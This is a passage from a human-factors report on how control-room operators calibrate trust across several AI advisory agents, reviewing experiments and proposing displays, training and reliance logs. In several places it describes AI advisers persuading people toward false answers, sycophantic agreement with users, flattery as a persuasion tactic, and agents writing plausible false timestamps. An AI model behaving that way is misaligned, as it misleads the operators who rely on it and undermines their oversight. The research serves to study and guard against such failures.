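The order of an agent's successes and failures also affects trust, at least among people who can recognise a failure. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed participants 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label from a simulated image classifier. Only 19 of the labels were correct. Some participants saw all the correct labels before the errors, while others saw the errors first. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the others knew little or nothing about it.

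Novices trusted the classifier too much in either order, probably because they could not spot its errors. Among the experienced participants, those who saw the errors first reported much lower trust on average over the session. This difference is weaker evidence of a lasting first impression than it seems, because participants rated their trust after every five photographs. Someone whose trust simply equalled the classifier's score so far would average about 17 per cent if the errors came first and 80 per cent if they came last.

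The better evidence comes from the end of the session, when everyone had seen the same 40 labels. Experienced participants still gave higher estimates of the classifier's accuracy if they had seen the correct labels first. Those who had seen the errors first were also less likely to revise their opinion in light of later labels. Only 8 of these 27 said their trust had risen, although the last 19 labels they saw were all correct. Another 11 said they distrusted the classifier throughout, and 5 said their trust had fallen. Of the 28 who began with correct labels, 21 described losing trust as the errors appeared.

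Licensed operators, like the entomologists, can recognise many errors for themselves. If they also form lasting first impressions, an agent that happens to make two errors in its first week could be at a disadvantage for much longer than its record justifies. However, an agent that goes from always wrong to always right is an extreme case, because a real agent's errors would be scattered among its successes.

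### Confident advice

When an operator never learns whether advice was right, she has to judge it by how it looks and sounds. Pescetelli and Yeung studied this in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018). They gave each participant four advisers, which makes their work the closest match here to a tool with several agents. In the first experiment, 46 volunteers glimpsed two boxes of dots and judged which contained more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty to keep each participant's accuracy at about 71 per cent. One of four simulated advisers then gave an opinion that began or ended with "I'm sure" or "I think". Each adviser had its own face and recorded voice. The participant could then change her answer and her confidence in it. Half the participants learned after each trial whether their final answer was right.

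Two advisers were right in 80 per cent of trials and two in 60 per cent. In each pair, one adviser was always right when it sounded sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. All four sounded sure half the time.

Participants could tell the advisers apart to some extent. They gave higher trust ratings to the accurate advisers and to those whose confidence was informative, and were influenced more by their advice. Feedback made no reliable difference to this. But whether an adviser sounded sure on a particular trial explained about 12 per cent of the variation in its influence, while its accuracy explained 2 per cent. Participants could therefore easily favour the less accurate adviser. For example, one adviser was right 60 per cent of the time whether or not it sounded sure. A participant swayed by its "I'm sure" would give it more weight than an 80 per cent adviser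 whose confidence was equally uninformative but that happened to say "I think".

The same experiment shows that an adviser with a lower score can deserve more attention. The 60 per cent adviser with informative confidence was right every time it sounded sure, but only one time in five when it did not. Someone who followed it when it sounded sure and chose the opposite when it did not would have been right in 90 per cent of trials, better than always following either of the 80 per cent advisers. An operator can benefit in this way only if an agent's confidence reliably tracks its accuracy. In Ji's experiment with language models it did not, since the most confident answers were right less often than hesitant ones.

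### Persuasive explanations

A language model can also argue for its answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people still follow such arguments when the adviser has a bad record. Each participant had only one adviser. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser running on GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether true or false.

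In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. The students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser disagreed with every student on a question the student had been unsure about.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth |
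|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

The record clearly mattered, but most students still switched to the answer of an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four. On average, about 40 per cent would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. Yet the students had noticed the poor record, rating their willingness to follow the always-wrong adviser in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the adviser that had always been right.

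Jones and colleagues report that an adviser's record helped people decide whose answers to adopt only when they received feedback. Across their experiments, people who received feedback adopted a helpful adviser's answers 67 per cent of the time and an unhelpful adviser's 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and the researchers conclude that the two advisers were equally persuasive. In the first experiment, true claims were also no more convincing than false ones. Students adopted false answers slightly more often than true ones in the last conversation, but the difference could be due to chance.

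A third experiment compared the conversations with one-line hints that only named an answer. The conversations were much more persuasive, but a good record did not increase their influence significantly more than it increased the influence of the hints. Argument seems to make people rely more on an adviser whether or not it is reliable. Operators using an advisory tool could therefore rely more on a poor agent that explains itself at length than on a better one that gives only a terse reading. The experiment gave each person only one adviser, so it cannot show this directly.

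Other research on explanations is divided. Nourani and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Papenmeier and others in which good explanations could not make people trust a bad classifier, and accuracy mattered more than explanation. But in a 2021 study by Bansal and others, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. The results may differ because people resist a good explanation when they can see for themselves that the answer is wrong. If so, explanations would mislead an operator most when she cannot check the answer.

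The gap between opinion and behaviour appears elsewhere too. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI advice. In the only one that deliberately introduced AI errors, people's reliance fell less than their trust ratings. An operator might correctly rank her agents by reliability on a questionnaire but still follow a less reliable one.

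### Expert labels

An agent's name is also a cue, so an operator may defer more to a "diagnosis expert" than to an "alarm assistant", whatever their records. To measure a label's effect, an experiment has to keep the advice the same and change only its stated source. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) used this design with American adults, who received identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Both groups were told that the source was 80 per cent accurate.

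Comparisons without that control are harder to interpret. In a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants adopted the answers of language-model advisers 83 per cent of the time and those of human advisers 65 per cent of the time. But the human advisers wrote their own messages, so the difference may come from the content of the messages.

The effect of a label may also depend on the stakes. In one study that Fike and colleagues reviewed, people's trust in AI advice fell relative to human advice when the risk was high. Fike and colleagues think signs of authority may make people defer to AI, but they consider the causes underexplored. None of these experiments tested the same AI agent with an expert title for some participants and a modest one for others, the comparison that would matter most for a tool with named roles.

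### Agreement with the operator's own view

People also trust advisers who agree with them. This is reasonable if the two make their mistakes independently. On a two-option question, someone who is right 70 per cent of the time will agree with an 80 per cent adviser in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent of cases, and with a 60 per cent adviser in 54 per cent. The better adviser agrees more often, but the 20-point gap in accuracy produces only an 8-point gap in agreement. By the standard used above, telling the advisers apart takes about 80 cases per adviser with feedback, but about 600 per adviser from agreement alone.

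Agreement becomes misleading when the adviser shares the person's mistakes. Pescetelli and Yeung created this situation in a second experiment, with 46 participants and the same dots task. The four advisers were again right in either 80 or 60 per cent of trials, and each agreed with the participant in either 80 or 60 per cent. The inaccurate adviser who usually agreed did so with 79 per cent of the participant's right answers and 83 per cent of the wrong ones, so its agreement was a slight sign that the participant was mistaken. The accurate adviser who often disagreed also agreed with 79 per cent of the right answers, but with only 17 per cent of the wrong ones.

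| Variation in trust ratings explained by | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser's accuracy | 20% | No detectable effect |
| The adviser's agreement with the participant | 6% | 18% |

Participants who received feedback mostly trusted the accurate advisers, though advisers who agreed with them still earned some extra trust. Without feedback, trust ratings followed agreement alone, which puts the agreeable adviser who was 60 per cent accurate ahead of the 80 per cent accurate adviser who often disagreed. This is the most direct evidence here that people can trust the less reliable of several advisers more. However, even without feedback, accurate advisers influenced participants' behaviour slightly more than inaccurate ones did, although agreement had the larger effect.

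A control-room operator and an agent may both rely on a summary that omits a failed sensor, in which case they will tend to agree and both be wrong. An agent that checks the raw signals will disagree with the operator, who may come to see it as the unreliable one. Some language models also tend to agree with users (sycophancy). *Trust Calibration* warns that this makes an agent feel more trustworthy even when its agreement is a fault. In the conversations Jones and colleagues analysed, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, although this is only a correlation.

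### Choosing between three advisers on moral questions

People do not always look for an adviser that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026), 121 people from the United States and Britain compared three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Participants first completed a questionnaire about their values, which the researchers used to work out which option each person's values favoured and to build the advisers accordingly. Participants then saw all three replies side by side and chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

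| Recommends the option the person's values favour? | Argues from the person's own values? | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Yes | No | 29% |

Park and colleagues conclude that people seeking advice prefer an adviser who shares their reasons but recommends the other option. However, participants may have ignored the reasons and chosen by recommendation alone. Two of the three advisers recommended the favoured option, and together they received 60 per cent of the choices. If participants had split those choices evenly, each of the two would have received 30 per cent, and the adviser recommending the other option would have led with 40 per cent. Separating the two explanations would have required a fourth adviser, with the other recommendation and the other reasons. The researchers also inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire instead of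 asking, so some participants may have agreed with the adviser that supposedly opposed them.

The preference also weakened when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks without seeing their replies. The adviser who matched both the participant's decision and reasons gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the one who matched only the reasons, and no adviser was consistently ahead. Participants declined all three advisers in 12 per cent of cases when they would only consult an adviser, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 per cent when it would act for them. All of these choices were hypothetical.

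The dilemmas had no right answers, so none of the three advisers was more reliable than the others, and the study cannot show that people favour a less reliable one. The technical equivalent would be an agent that accepts the operator's reading of the signals but reaches a different diagnosis. The operator might welcome this second opinion while she is still thinking, but prefer an agent that agrees with her once she has to act. If so, the agent she consults most often may not be the one whose advice she follows.

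## Which design and training measures help operators tell agents apart?

An operator can misjudge her agents because she doesn't distinguish between them, has seen them handle too few cases, or relies on cues such as whether they agree with her. Designers can change what the screen shows about each agent, and instructors can change the experience she gets before she has to rely on them. Researchers have tested some of these measures, mostly with students or online participants and often with a single aid. None of the experiments below tested trained operators working with several language-model agents.

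| Measure | Mismatch it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate names and voices | Too little difference | One experiment with students |
| Track record for each task | All three | Experiments, mostly with single or very simple aids |
| Confidence for each answer | Following an agent on the wrong cases | Experiments, mostly with single advisers |
| Showing each part of merged advice | Too little difference | One experiment with a single AI |
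| Sources, role limits, pass messages, agent status, structured summaries | All three | Proposal |
| Meeting an agent's failures in training | Too little difference, through trust in a poor agent | Two process-control experiments, each with one aid |
| Practice with conflicting advice, retraining after a model change | Wrong direction | Proposal |
| Judging before seeing advice | Wrong direction, through borrowed opinions | No direct comparison with advice first |

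### Separate names and voices

If operators trust their agents too equally, one possible remedy is to make the agents easier to tell apart. Different colours and shapes had little effect in earlier experiments with drones and robots, so Lopez and colleagues tried voices. In their study, 82 students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms to given levels. For each room, a student could move a slider or leave the job to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the rest had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice.

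In the first 12 rounds, the automation in every room worked perfectly. In the next 48, the living-room automation worked 60 per cent of the time, while the automation in the other three rooms still worked perfectly. After each job, the assistant named the room and reported whether the job had succeeded. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 at the end of each phase.

| Average trust in the automation of | One voice: before → after | Four voices: before → after |
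|---|---|---|
| Living room (became unreliable) | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 → 68 | 46 → 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 → 65 | 45 → 43 |
| Dining room | 46 → 63 | 44 → 41 |

With four voices, students' trust fell clearly only for the living room, and the small drops for the other rooms could be due to chance. With one voice, trust changed for every room, rising for the three reliable ones. Lopez and colleagues conclude that one voice led students towards system-wide trust and four voices towards component-specific trust, because component-specific trust in a room should change only when that room's reliability changes.

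The results can also be read as favouring the single voice. By the end, students with one voice trusted the good rooms 44 points more than the living room, compared with 18 points for students with four voices. The actual difference in reliability was 40 points. Trust ratings are not percentages of correct answers, so these gaps are not exactly comparable, but students with one voice clearly distinguished more sharply between good and bad automation. It was also reasonable for trust in the good rooms to rise, since the first 12 rounds were a short trial and those rooms then worked without error for another 48. Students with four voices gave each good assistant about 17 jobs in that time, saw no failures, and trusted it no more than before. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the single-voice group may have calibrated its trust better, though they prefer the other explanation.

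The number of voices had no detectable effect on what students did. Overall, after the living-room automation became unreliable, they used it less and used the other rooms' automation more. The task was easy and unhurried, and students left fewer than half the jobs to the automation in the first phase, whereas an operator in the middle of a transient has less freedom to choose whether to use it.

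In the experiment, the assistant announced its own failures and said which room they concerned, which helped both groups. A language-model agent that picks the wrong procedure, however, usually presents it as the right one, and separate voices would not alert the operator to the error.

Lopez and colleagues consider it an advantage that a designer can add voices without changing the underlying software. In a control room, this could do harm. If an alarm agent and a procedure agent run on the same model, giving them distinct characters would encourage the operator to distrust only one when the fault may lie in both. Separate identities help only where the agents fail independently of each other.

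A persona can also give the operator something irrelevant to judge. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people to predict a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted a second meeting. Some participants had three plain AI advisers, and others had three with faces, names and a conversational tone. The personas made no detectable difference to accuracy or to how often participants followed the majority. One participant said an adviser called William "felt a bit pushy", although every adviser was right in exactly 70 per cent of cases. The researchers measured only whether people followed the majority, so they could not tell whether anyone discounted William in particular.

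Names that describe a function, such as "alarm list" or "procedure search", seem safer than character names or expert titles because they at least remind the operator what the agent's track record covers. No experiment here has compared the two kinds of name.

### Track records and stated confidence

A displayed performance record could show an operator which agent is more reliable, which a clear name does not. For instance, the screen might show next to the procedure agent's answers that, since its last update, it has found the right document in 190 of 200 requests and judged entry conditions correctly in 30 of 50. The operator could then rely on the agent to find documents and check entry conditions herself.

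A shared record also pools more experience than one person can gather. Distinguishing an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time from one that is right 80 per cent of the time takes about 200 judged cases of each. An operator who sees four cases a week from each agent would need almost a year to collect them. Five crews working at the same rate would need ten weeks, provided someone establishes which answers were right. Pooling makes it less likely that a few unlucky early errors will put operators off a good agent, and it lets an operator see when an agent she has stopped consulting is doing well for other crews.

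The display has to show the number of cases behind each percentage, because a percentage from a short record looks as reliable as one from a long record. At 95 per cent confidence, an agent that was right in 9 of 10 cases could have a true reliability anywhere from about 55 to almost 100 per cent. For an agent that was right in 180 of 200 cases, the range is about 85 to 94 per cent.

Early tests suggest that such information changes beliefs more easily than behaviour. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In a 2008 study by Wang and others, people who knew the reliability of a combat identification aid trusted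 it and relied on it more than those who did not. Mehrotra and colleagues present this as appropriate reliance, though more reliance is an improvement only if the aid was reliable enough to justify it. Each experiment used only one aid.

Results are mixed when people have several aids or advisers. In the earlier experiment, trust in the good drones fell even when participants had performance information, but feedback led Pescetelli and Yeung's participants to trust accurate advisers over merely agreeable ones. This is fairly strong evidence that people with several advisers need to know how the advice turned out, though it does not show that a summary figure on a screen would work as well as seeing each outcome.

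A displayed record can also worsen an operator's judgement of an agent. It may favour an agent that receives easy cases, and after a model change it describes software that is no longer running. The operator might also trust a displayed percentage over her own correct impression that the agent has recently deteriorated.

A confidence display shows how sure an agent is about the current case, whereas a record covers many cases. The display could help an operator follow a generally good agent without following its doubtful answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people became better at telling right advice from wrong after seeing how likely the advice was to be correct, how uncertain the AI was, or where the AI tended to err.

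All this depends on the agents' stated confidence being informative. *Trust Calibration* considers confidence indicators problematic for language models because their stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, especially on difficult questions. The same number may also mean different things from different agents. If the alarm agent is right 95 per cent of the time when it reports 0.9, and the procedure agent only 60 per cent, an operator who compares the two numbers will treat their answers as equally reliable.

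A developer could replace each agent's stated confidence with its measured success rate at that confidence level. In Ji's experiment, this display would have shown a lower figure beside the most confident answers than beside moderately confident ones, so an operator would have known to ignore how sure the agents sounded. The correction is simple to calculate, but it needs enough judged cases at each confidence level, and a new set for each new model.

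### Following one alarm through a workroom

Hildebrandt proposes measures that show operators the basis for each claim. They are meant to keep an agent from gaining authority through its title or tone. Like the rest of his proposal, they have not been tested with operators. An invented alarm illustrates how they would work together.

At 10:14 the feedwater pump's low-suction-pressure alarm comes up. The alarm agent posts it with the time and the query that found it, but does not suggest a cause because its role excludes diagnosis. The operator then addresses the procedure agent directly so that the other agents do not all reply. The procedure agent returns the relevant section with the procedure's number and revision, and keeps the quoted caution about the standby pump separate from its own interpretation. It adds that nobody has yet checked whether the entry conditions hold.

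An equipment agent reports that the standby pump is available, citing a maintenance record from 06:00. The reviewer agent objects that the record is more than four hours old and that a plant signal read at 10:15 shows the pump as unavailable. When the software prompts the conversation listener for a contribution, the listener posts a pass message. This is a short logged entry in which an agent declines to speak and gives the reason: it has no update, another agent has already answered, the question is outside its role, or the evidence is insufficient.

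Another agent, which searches records of similar events at other plants, posts nothing. Its status line shows that it has timed out and last received new information at 10:09. Without that line, as Hildebrandt warns, the others might treat its silence as agreement. He wants the status to include the agent's response time and the time of its last tool result, so that the crew can spot an outdated answer.

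At 10:17 the coordinator writes a summary. It lists the alarm as an observation, the procedure as a recommendation, and the pump's availability as unresolved, with both sources and their times. An operator who has just returned to her desk can ask what has changed since 10:10 and what the agents still disagree about, without reading the whole exchange. She can also pause the agents' discussion while she inspects the evidence.

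These details help her decide how far to extend her distrust. The equipment agent was wrong because it used an old record, so she has reason to doubt any other information from that record, whichever agent reports it, but little reason to doubt the equipment agent's live readings. For the night-shift operator, a revision number beside each of the procedure agent's answers would show whether someone had fixed the fault that made her distrust it.

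These measures have drawbacks. Sources and times give operators more to read, and a crew in a hurry may take the mere presence of a source as proof. The procedure agent could cite the right section and still misinterpret it. Ordinary software should attach the sources and times, since a language model can write a false timestamp that looks real. Pass messages can also reassure operators too much. Hildebrandt regards a reviewer's pass as only a weak sign that a claim is correct, and an agent may pass when it should have spoken. To test the measures directly, developers could ask operators partway through a simulated event what evidence supports the current recommendation, then compare answers with and without the measures.

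### One merged answer or several named ones

A coordinator can undo much of the benefit of these measures by merging the agents' contributions into one recommendation. Hildebrandt warns that a coordinator asked to synthesise may remove minority objections. It may also remove the information an operator needs to learn which agent deserves more trust.

Suppose the merged advice is right only when both the alarm agent (90 per cent reliable) and the procedure agent (70 per cent) are right, and their errors are independent. The advice will then be right in 63 per cent of cases. Two agents that were each right about 79 per cent of the time would produce the same record. An operator who sees only merged answers and their outcomes cannot tell the two cases apart, however long she uses the tool, so she can form only one level of trust in the whole tool.

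Showing each agent's verdict alongside the combined one lets people decide how much to trust each agent, but they may use the separate verdicts badly. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The language model GPT-5.1 assessed each car once from its photographs, once from its specifications, and once from both together. Half the participants saw only the combined verdict, and the other half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

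| | Combined verdict only | Separate verdicts also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts agree: followed right advice | 71% | 80% |
| Separate verdicts agree: rejected wrong advice | 38% | 25% |
| Separate verdicts disagree: followed right advice | 69% | 69% |
| Separate verdicts disagree: rejected wrong advice | 46% | 47% |

Participants treated agreement as confirmation, although it did not indicate whether the advice was right. Seeing agreement made them follow good and bad advice alike, while seeing disagreement had no effect. Ignoring disagreement did them little harm in this case because it did not predict errors either. In a tool where disagreement did predict errors, an operator who ignored it would miss a useful warning.

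Written explanations had a better effect, raising the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, but only because participants followed the AI more often, not because they found more of its mistakes. In every version, participants did worse than the 75 per cent they would have scored by always following the AI. The experiment involved two kinds of input to one AI, and participants had no reason to regard these as separate agents. Participants were also never told the correct answers, so they could not learn whether the photographs or the specifications gave the better verdict.

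People do react to disagreement when it comes from separate advisers. In their first study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave 260 participants one, three or five AI advisers. Three advisers led to better decisions than one on two of the three tasks, with 74 against 71 per cent correct on the income task. Five brought no further gain. On the income task, participants who were right at first kept their answer against a wrong majority on a three-member panel 21 per cent of the time if the panel was unanimous and 60 per cent of the time if one adviser dissented. Dissent also made participants less likely to correct a wrong answer. When the majority was right, they switched to its answer 90 per cent of the time if the panel was unanimous but only 46 per cent of the time if it was divided.

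With five advisers, a three-to-two split did not improve accuracy and lowered participants' confidence. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found similar results when human peers gave a second opinion alongside an AI's advice. Mishra and colleagues report that a dissenting opinion reduced reliance on the AI whether or not it was right. In all these cases, people adjusted how much they followed advice in general. They had little basis for deciding which adviser to believe, because they had seen no record that distinguished one from another.

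There is a reasonable case for giving the operator only one source of advice. Hildebrandt accepts that one agent with good tools is usually easier to validate and supervise when the task is only to answer questions. Several agents produce more messages, summaries and disagreements, and an operator with two minutes to act may be unable to use any of them. If a developer has measured the agents' reliability and how much their errors overlap, software can also combine their answers more accurately than the operator can.

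That argument depends on the measurements being right and on her having no information the software lacks. When a sensor fails or a document index is out of date, she needs to know which part of the recommendation to discard. A single voice can tell her this if it names the source of each part and leaves real disagreements unresolved. The smart-home students with one assistant had a similar arrangement because it always named the room, and they distinguished the good rooms from the bad one very well. I would start with that arrangement and add separate speakers only where crews need to question an agent directly. It is untested whether this works as well for procedures and alarms as it does for lights.

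As another compromise, Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining what such conflicts have meant for reliability. This would avoid falsely reassuring operators when the verdicts agree. However, it would help only if disagreement predicted errors in that tool, and operators might still come to read the absence of a warning as agreement.

### Meeting each agent's failures in training

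An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time and answers three questions a week makes an error about once every seven weeks. A new operator could therefore trust it completely for a month or two before seeing it make an error. *Trust Calibration* recommends exposing operators to an AI's errors in training, because seeing only its successes leads to overtrust.

Experiments on process control give this some support. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced faults that the aid missed, while the others were only told that it might fail. Afterwards, those who had experienced misses monitored the plant more carefully for missed alarms and made fewer omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning.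 But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and made as many commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation.

With only 24 participants, the lack of an effect on diagnosis is weak evidence. Still, the result suggests that instructors should not expect training on one kind of failure to prepare operators for another. Training for the alarm agent should include missed alarms. Training for the procedure agent should include a plausible but outdated document and an entry condition that the agent wrongly classifies as met. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would not address any of these failures specifically, and might lower operators' trust in all the agents equally.

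Training of this kind can easily lower trust too much. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that a fault-management aid's failures affected trust, and how carefully people checked the aid, more strongly than its correct recommendations did. Suppose an operator expects an agent to be right 90 per cent of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it give nine right answers out of ten. If a training session shows her seven right answers and three failures, and she takes them as typical, her estimate should fall to 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent. Even if the agent is right 95 per cent of the time, she will need about 40 more cases to return to 90 per cent, which will take about three months at three questions a week.

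Instructors can reduce this risk by explaining that they chose the failures deliberately and by giving the agent's real error rate alongside those failures. They should also show failures for every agent. If only the procedure agent fails in the simulator, the operator may come to prefer the alarm agent because of the exercise's design.

### Conflicting advice and new versions

Practice with disagreements between agents would target the most harmful mismatch, in which an operator sides with the less reliable agent. In one exercise, the usually more reliable agent could be wrong because of a failed sensor shown on the display. In another, two agents could agree because both had read the same faulty summary. The operator would have to find the source and time of each claim before choosing, then learn the right answer. Hildebrandt says developers should test a workroom in scenarios that include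 conflicting procedure interpretations, delayed tool results and agents that time out. Instructors could use the same scenarios as drills.

No experiment described here has tested such drills. Operators may learn to favour the usually weaker agent if instructors mostly choose exercises in which it is right because those make more interesting stories. The mix of outcomes should match the agents' real records, or the instructor should explain why it does not.

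Another proposal is to retrain operators after a model change, because what they know about an agent's weak spots may no longer apply. A plant could keep a set of past events with known answers and run every new version on them. Operators would then practise on the cases where the old and new versions gave different answers, which would take less time than repeating the full course.

Developers who know which events are in a fixed set may tune the model to handle them well, and its performance on those events would then overstate its reliability elsewhere. Frequent updates could also tire operators, or lead them to conclude that nothing they learn about an agent is worth remembering. Scheduling changes less often may improve their judgement more than repeated retraining.

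### Asking for the operator's judgement first

If an operator forms her own view before reading the agents' answers, her view stays independent of theirs, and she learns whether an agent corrects her mistakes or only repeats what she already knew. This is one of a group of measures that make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and others in which such measures reduced overreliance but required more effort.

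*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports two online studies in which participants played a commander deciding whether a probe should land on Mars. Some first studied the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms near the landing site, and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Others went straight to six charts that assessed the proposed trajectory. Everyone made an initial judgement, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. The AI was always right in one study and right 60 per cent of the time in the other, where it failed under a particular condition that participants had to discover.

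The participants who saw the background information first made better judgements before and after the AI's advice. They were also better at recognising where the AI went wrong, and their trust matched its reliability more closely. The experiment therefore supports giving operators background information first. Because everyone judged before seeing the recommendation, it does not show that judging first is better than seeing the advice first.

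Asking operators to judge before they see an agent's advice may strengthen their tendency to trust agents that agree with them. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants, who also committed to an answer before hearing advice, favoured advisers who agreed with them when they had no feedback. An operator who has just recorded a diagnosis may favour the agent that confirms it. Asking for a judgement first therefore works best when operators also get feedback on who was right. It also takes time, and it cannot apply to an alarm the operator learns about from the agent itself. Designers could reserve it for diagnoses and procedure choices where the crew has several minutes to spare.

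## How can a control room monitor reliance on each agent?

Operators may rely on the wrong agent even with a clear display and good training. To detect this, a plant has to record what operators do with each agent's advice and later establish whether the advice was right. The procedure below is a proposal that combines standard measures, and no experiment described here has tested it with a multi-agent tool. Its figures are invented. The evidence on how people handle wrong advice comes mostly from studies of doctors and pilots.

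### The reliance log

Each log entry should cover one claim, because a procedure agent can find the right document but misjudge an entry condition in the same message.

1. When an agent gives advice, the software stores the text, the time, the agent's name, and the versions of its model, instructions and document index.
2. The software labels the task from a fixed list, such as "find a procedure" or "judge an entry condition".
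3. It records whether the operator followed the advice, rejected it or never opened it.
4. A reviewer later decides whether the advice was right and notes the evidence.
5. For each agent and task type, an analyst counts the right and wrong advice that operators followed and rejected.

The third step is hard because an operator who opens the recommended procedure might have chosen it anyway, and one who never opened the message has not rejected the advice. Missed faults are even harder to record, because the agent produces nothing to log. Reviewers therefore have to add an entry for every fault that the alarm agent should have reported, and note whether the crew was still checking for that fault.

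Suppose the log holds 100 entries for each of two agents. Each entry records an agent's answer to the same type of yes-or-no question, so an operator who rejects an answer acts on the opposite one.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | 60 | 76 |
| Right advice, rejected | 30 | 4 |
| Wrong advice, followed | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 6 | 5 |
| Reliability | 90% | 80% |
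| Reliance | 64% | 91% |

Operators rely more on Agent B, although Agent A is right more often. The 27-point gap in reliance is far too large to be due to chance, but the 10-point gap in reliability is only just large enough to rule chance out. The plant should therefore collect more cases before telling crews that Agent A is better.

Whether operators should follow A more or B less depends on both the percentages and how harmful the two kinds of mistake are. The next table counts one unit of harm each time an operator rejects right advice, and either one or nine units each time she follows wrong advice.

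| Harm per 100 cases | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Both mistakes equally harmful** | | |
| What operators did | 34 | 19 |
| Always following | 10 | 20 |
| Always rejecting | 90 | 80 |
| **Following wrong advice nine times as harmful** | | |
| What operators did | 66 | 139 |
| Always following | 90 | 180 |
| Always rejecting | 90 | 80 |

If following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally harmful, operators do about as well with B as they would by always following it, and their main problem is that they reject too much of A's advice. If following wrong advice is nine times as harmful, their caution with A helps, but they would do better to ignore B. The plant has to decide how harmful each mistake is before it decides which habit to correct.

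### Spotting errors and being willing to follow

How often an operator follows an agent depends on how well she can tell its right advice from its wrong advice and on how willing she is to follow it in general. Signal detection theory, which Douer and Meyer use for simple classification aids, measures the two separately.

The first measure is called sensitivity, or *d*′. With right advice as the signal to be detected, it is

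*d*′ = *z*(share of right advice followed) − *z*(share of wrong advice followed)

where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Operators followed 67 per cent of A's right advice and 40 per cent of its wrong advice, which gives 0.43 + 0.25 = 0.68. For B the shares are 95 and 75 per cent, which give 1.64 − 0.67 = 0.97. A value of zero would mean that operators followed right and wrong advice equally often. The difference between 0.68 and 0.97 could easily be chance, since A made only 10 errors and B only 20.

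The second measure is the response criterion, which is minus half the sum of the same two *z* values. It is −0.09 for A, almost neutral, and −1.16 for B, a strong tendency to follow. This difference is too large to be chance. The log shows that operators accept B's advice much more readily than A's, but it gives no good evidence that they are better at spotting one agent's errors. Training them to find faults in procedures would therefore not correct their readiness to follow B.

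Douer and Meyer also give a formula for the best criterion. For an agent with reliability *p*, it becomes

β = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (harm of following wrong advice)/(harm of rejecting right advice)

The operator should follow the advice if her own observations are at least β times as likely when the advice is right as when it is wrong. If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful, β is 0.11 for A and 0.25 for B. She should then reject advice only if her evidence against it is stronger than nine to one for A or four to one for B. If following wrong advice is nine times as harmful as rejecting right advice, β rises to 1 for A and 2.25 for B. The more reliable agent has the lower threshold whatever the ratio of harms, so the operators in the example have the order wrong.

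That conclusion holds only if both agents' mistakes are equally serious. If A advises on isolating a safety pump and B on which display to open, an operator may be right to follow A less often even though it is more reliable. A plant should therefore compare agents on the same task where it can, and otherwise state the consequences of mistakes on each task.

### Recording the operator's judgement first

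To tell whether advice changed an operator's mind, a control room needs more than a log of the advice she followed. Raees and Papangelis describe two suitable measures, which Schemmer and others introduced in 2023. Both require the operator to record her own answer before she sees the advice.

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which she changed to the right answer, counting only those where she was wrong at first and the agent was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her answer, counting only those where she was right at first and the agent was wrong. Suppose her first answers for the cases in the earlier log were as follows.

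| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Operator wrong at first, agent right | 40 | 20 |
| She changed to the right answer | 10 (25%) | 16 (80%) |
| Operator right at first, agent wrong | 7 | 10 |
| She kept the right answer | 6 (86%) | 5 (50%) |

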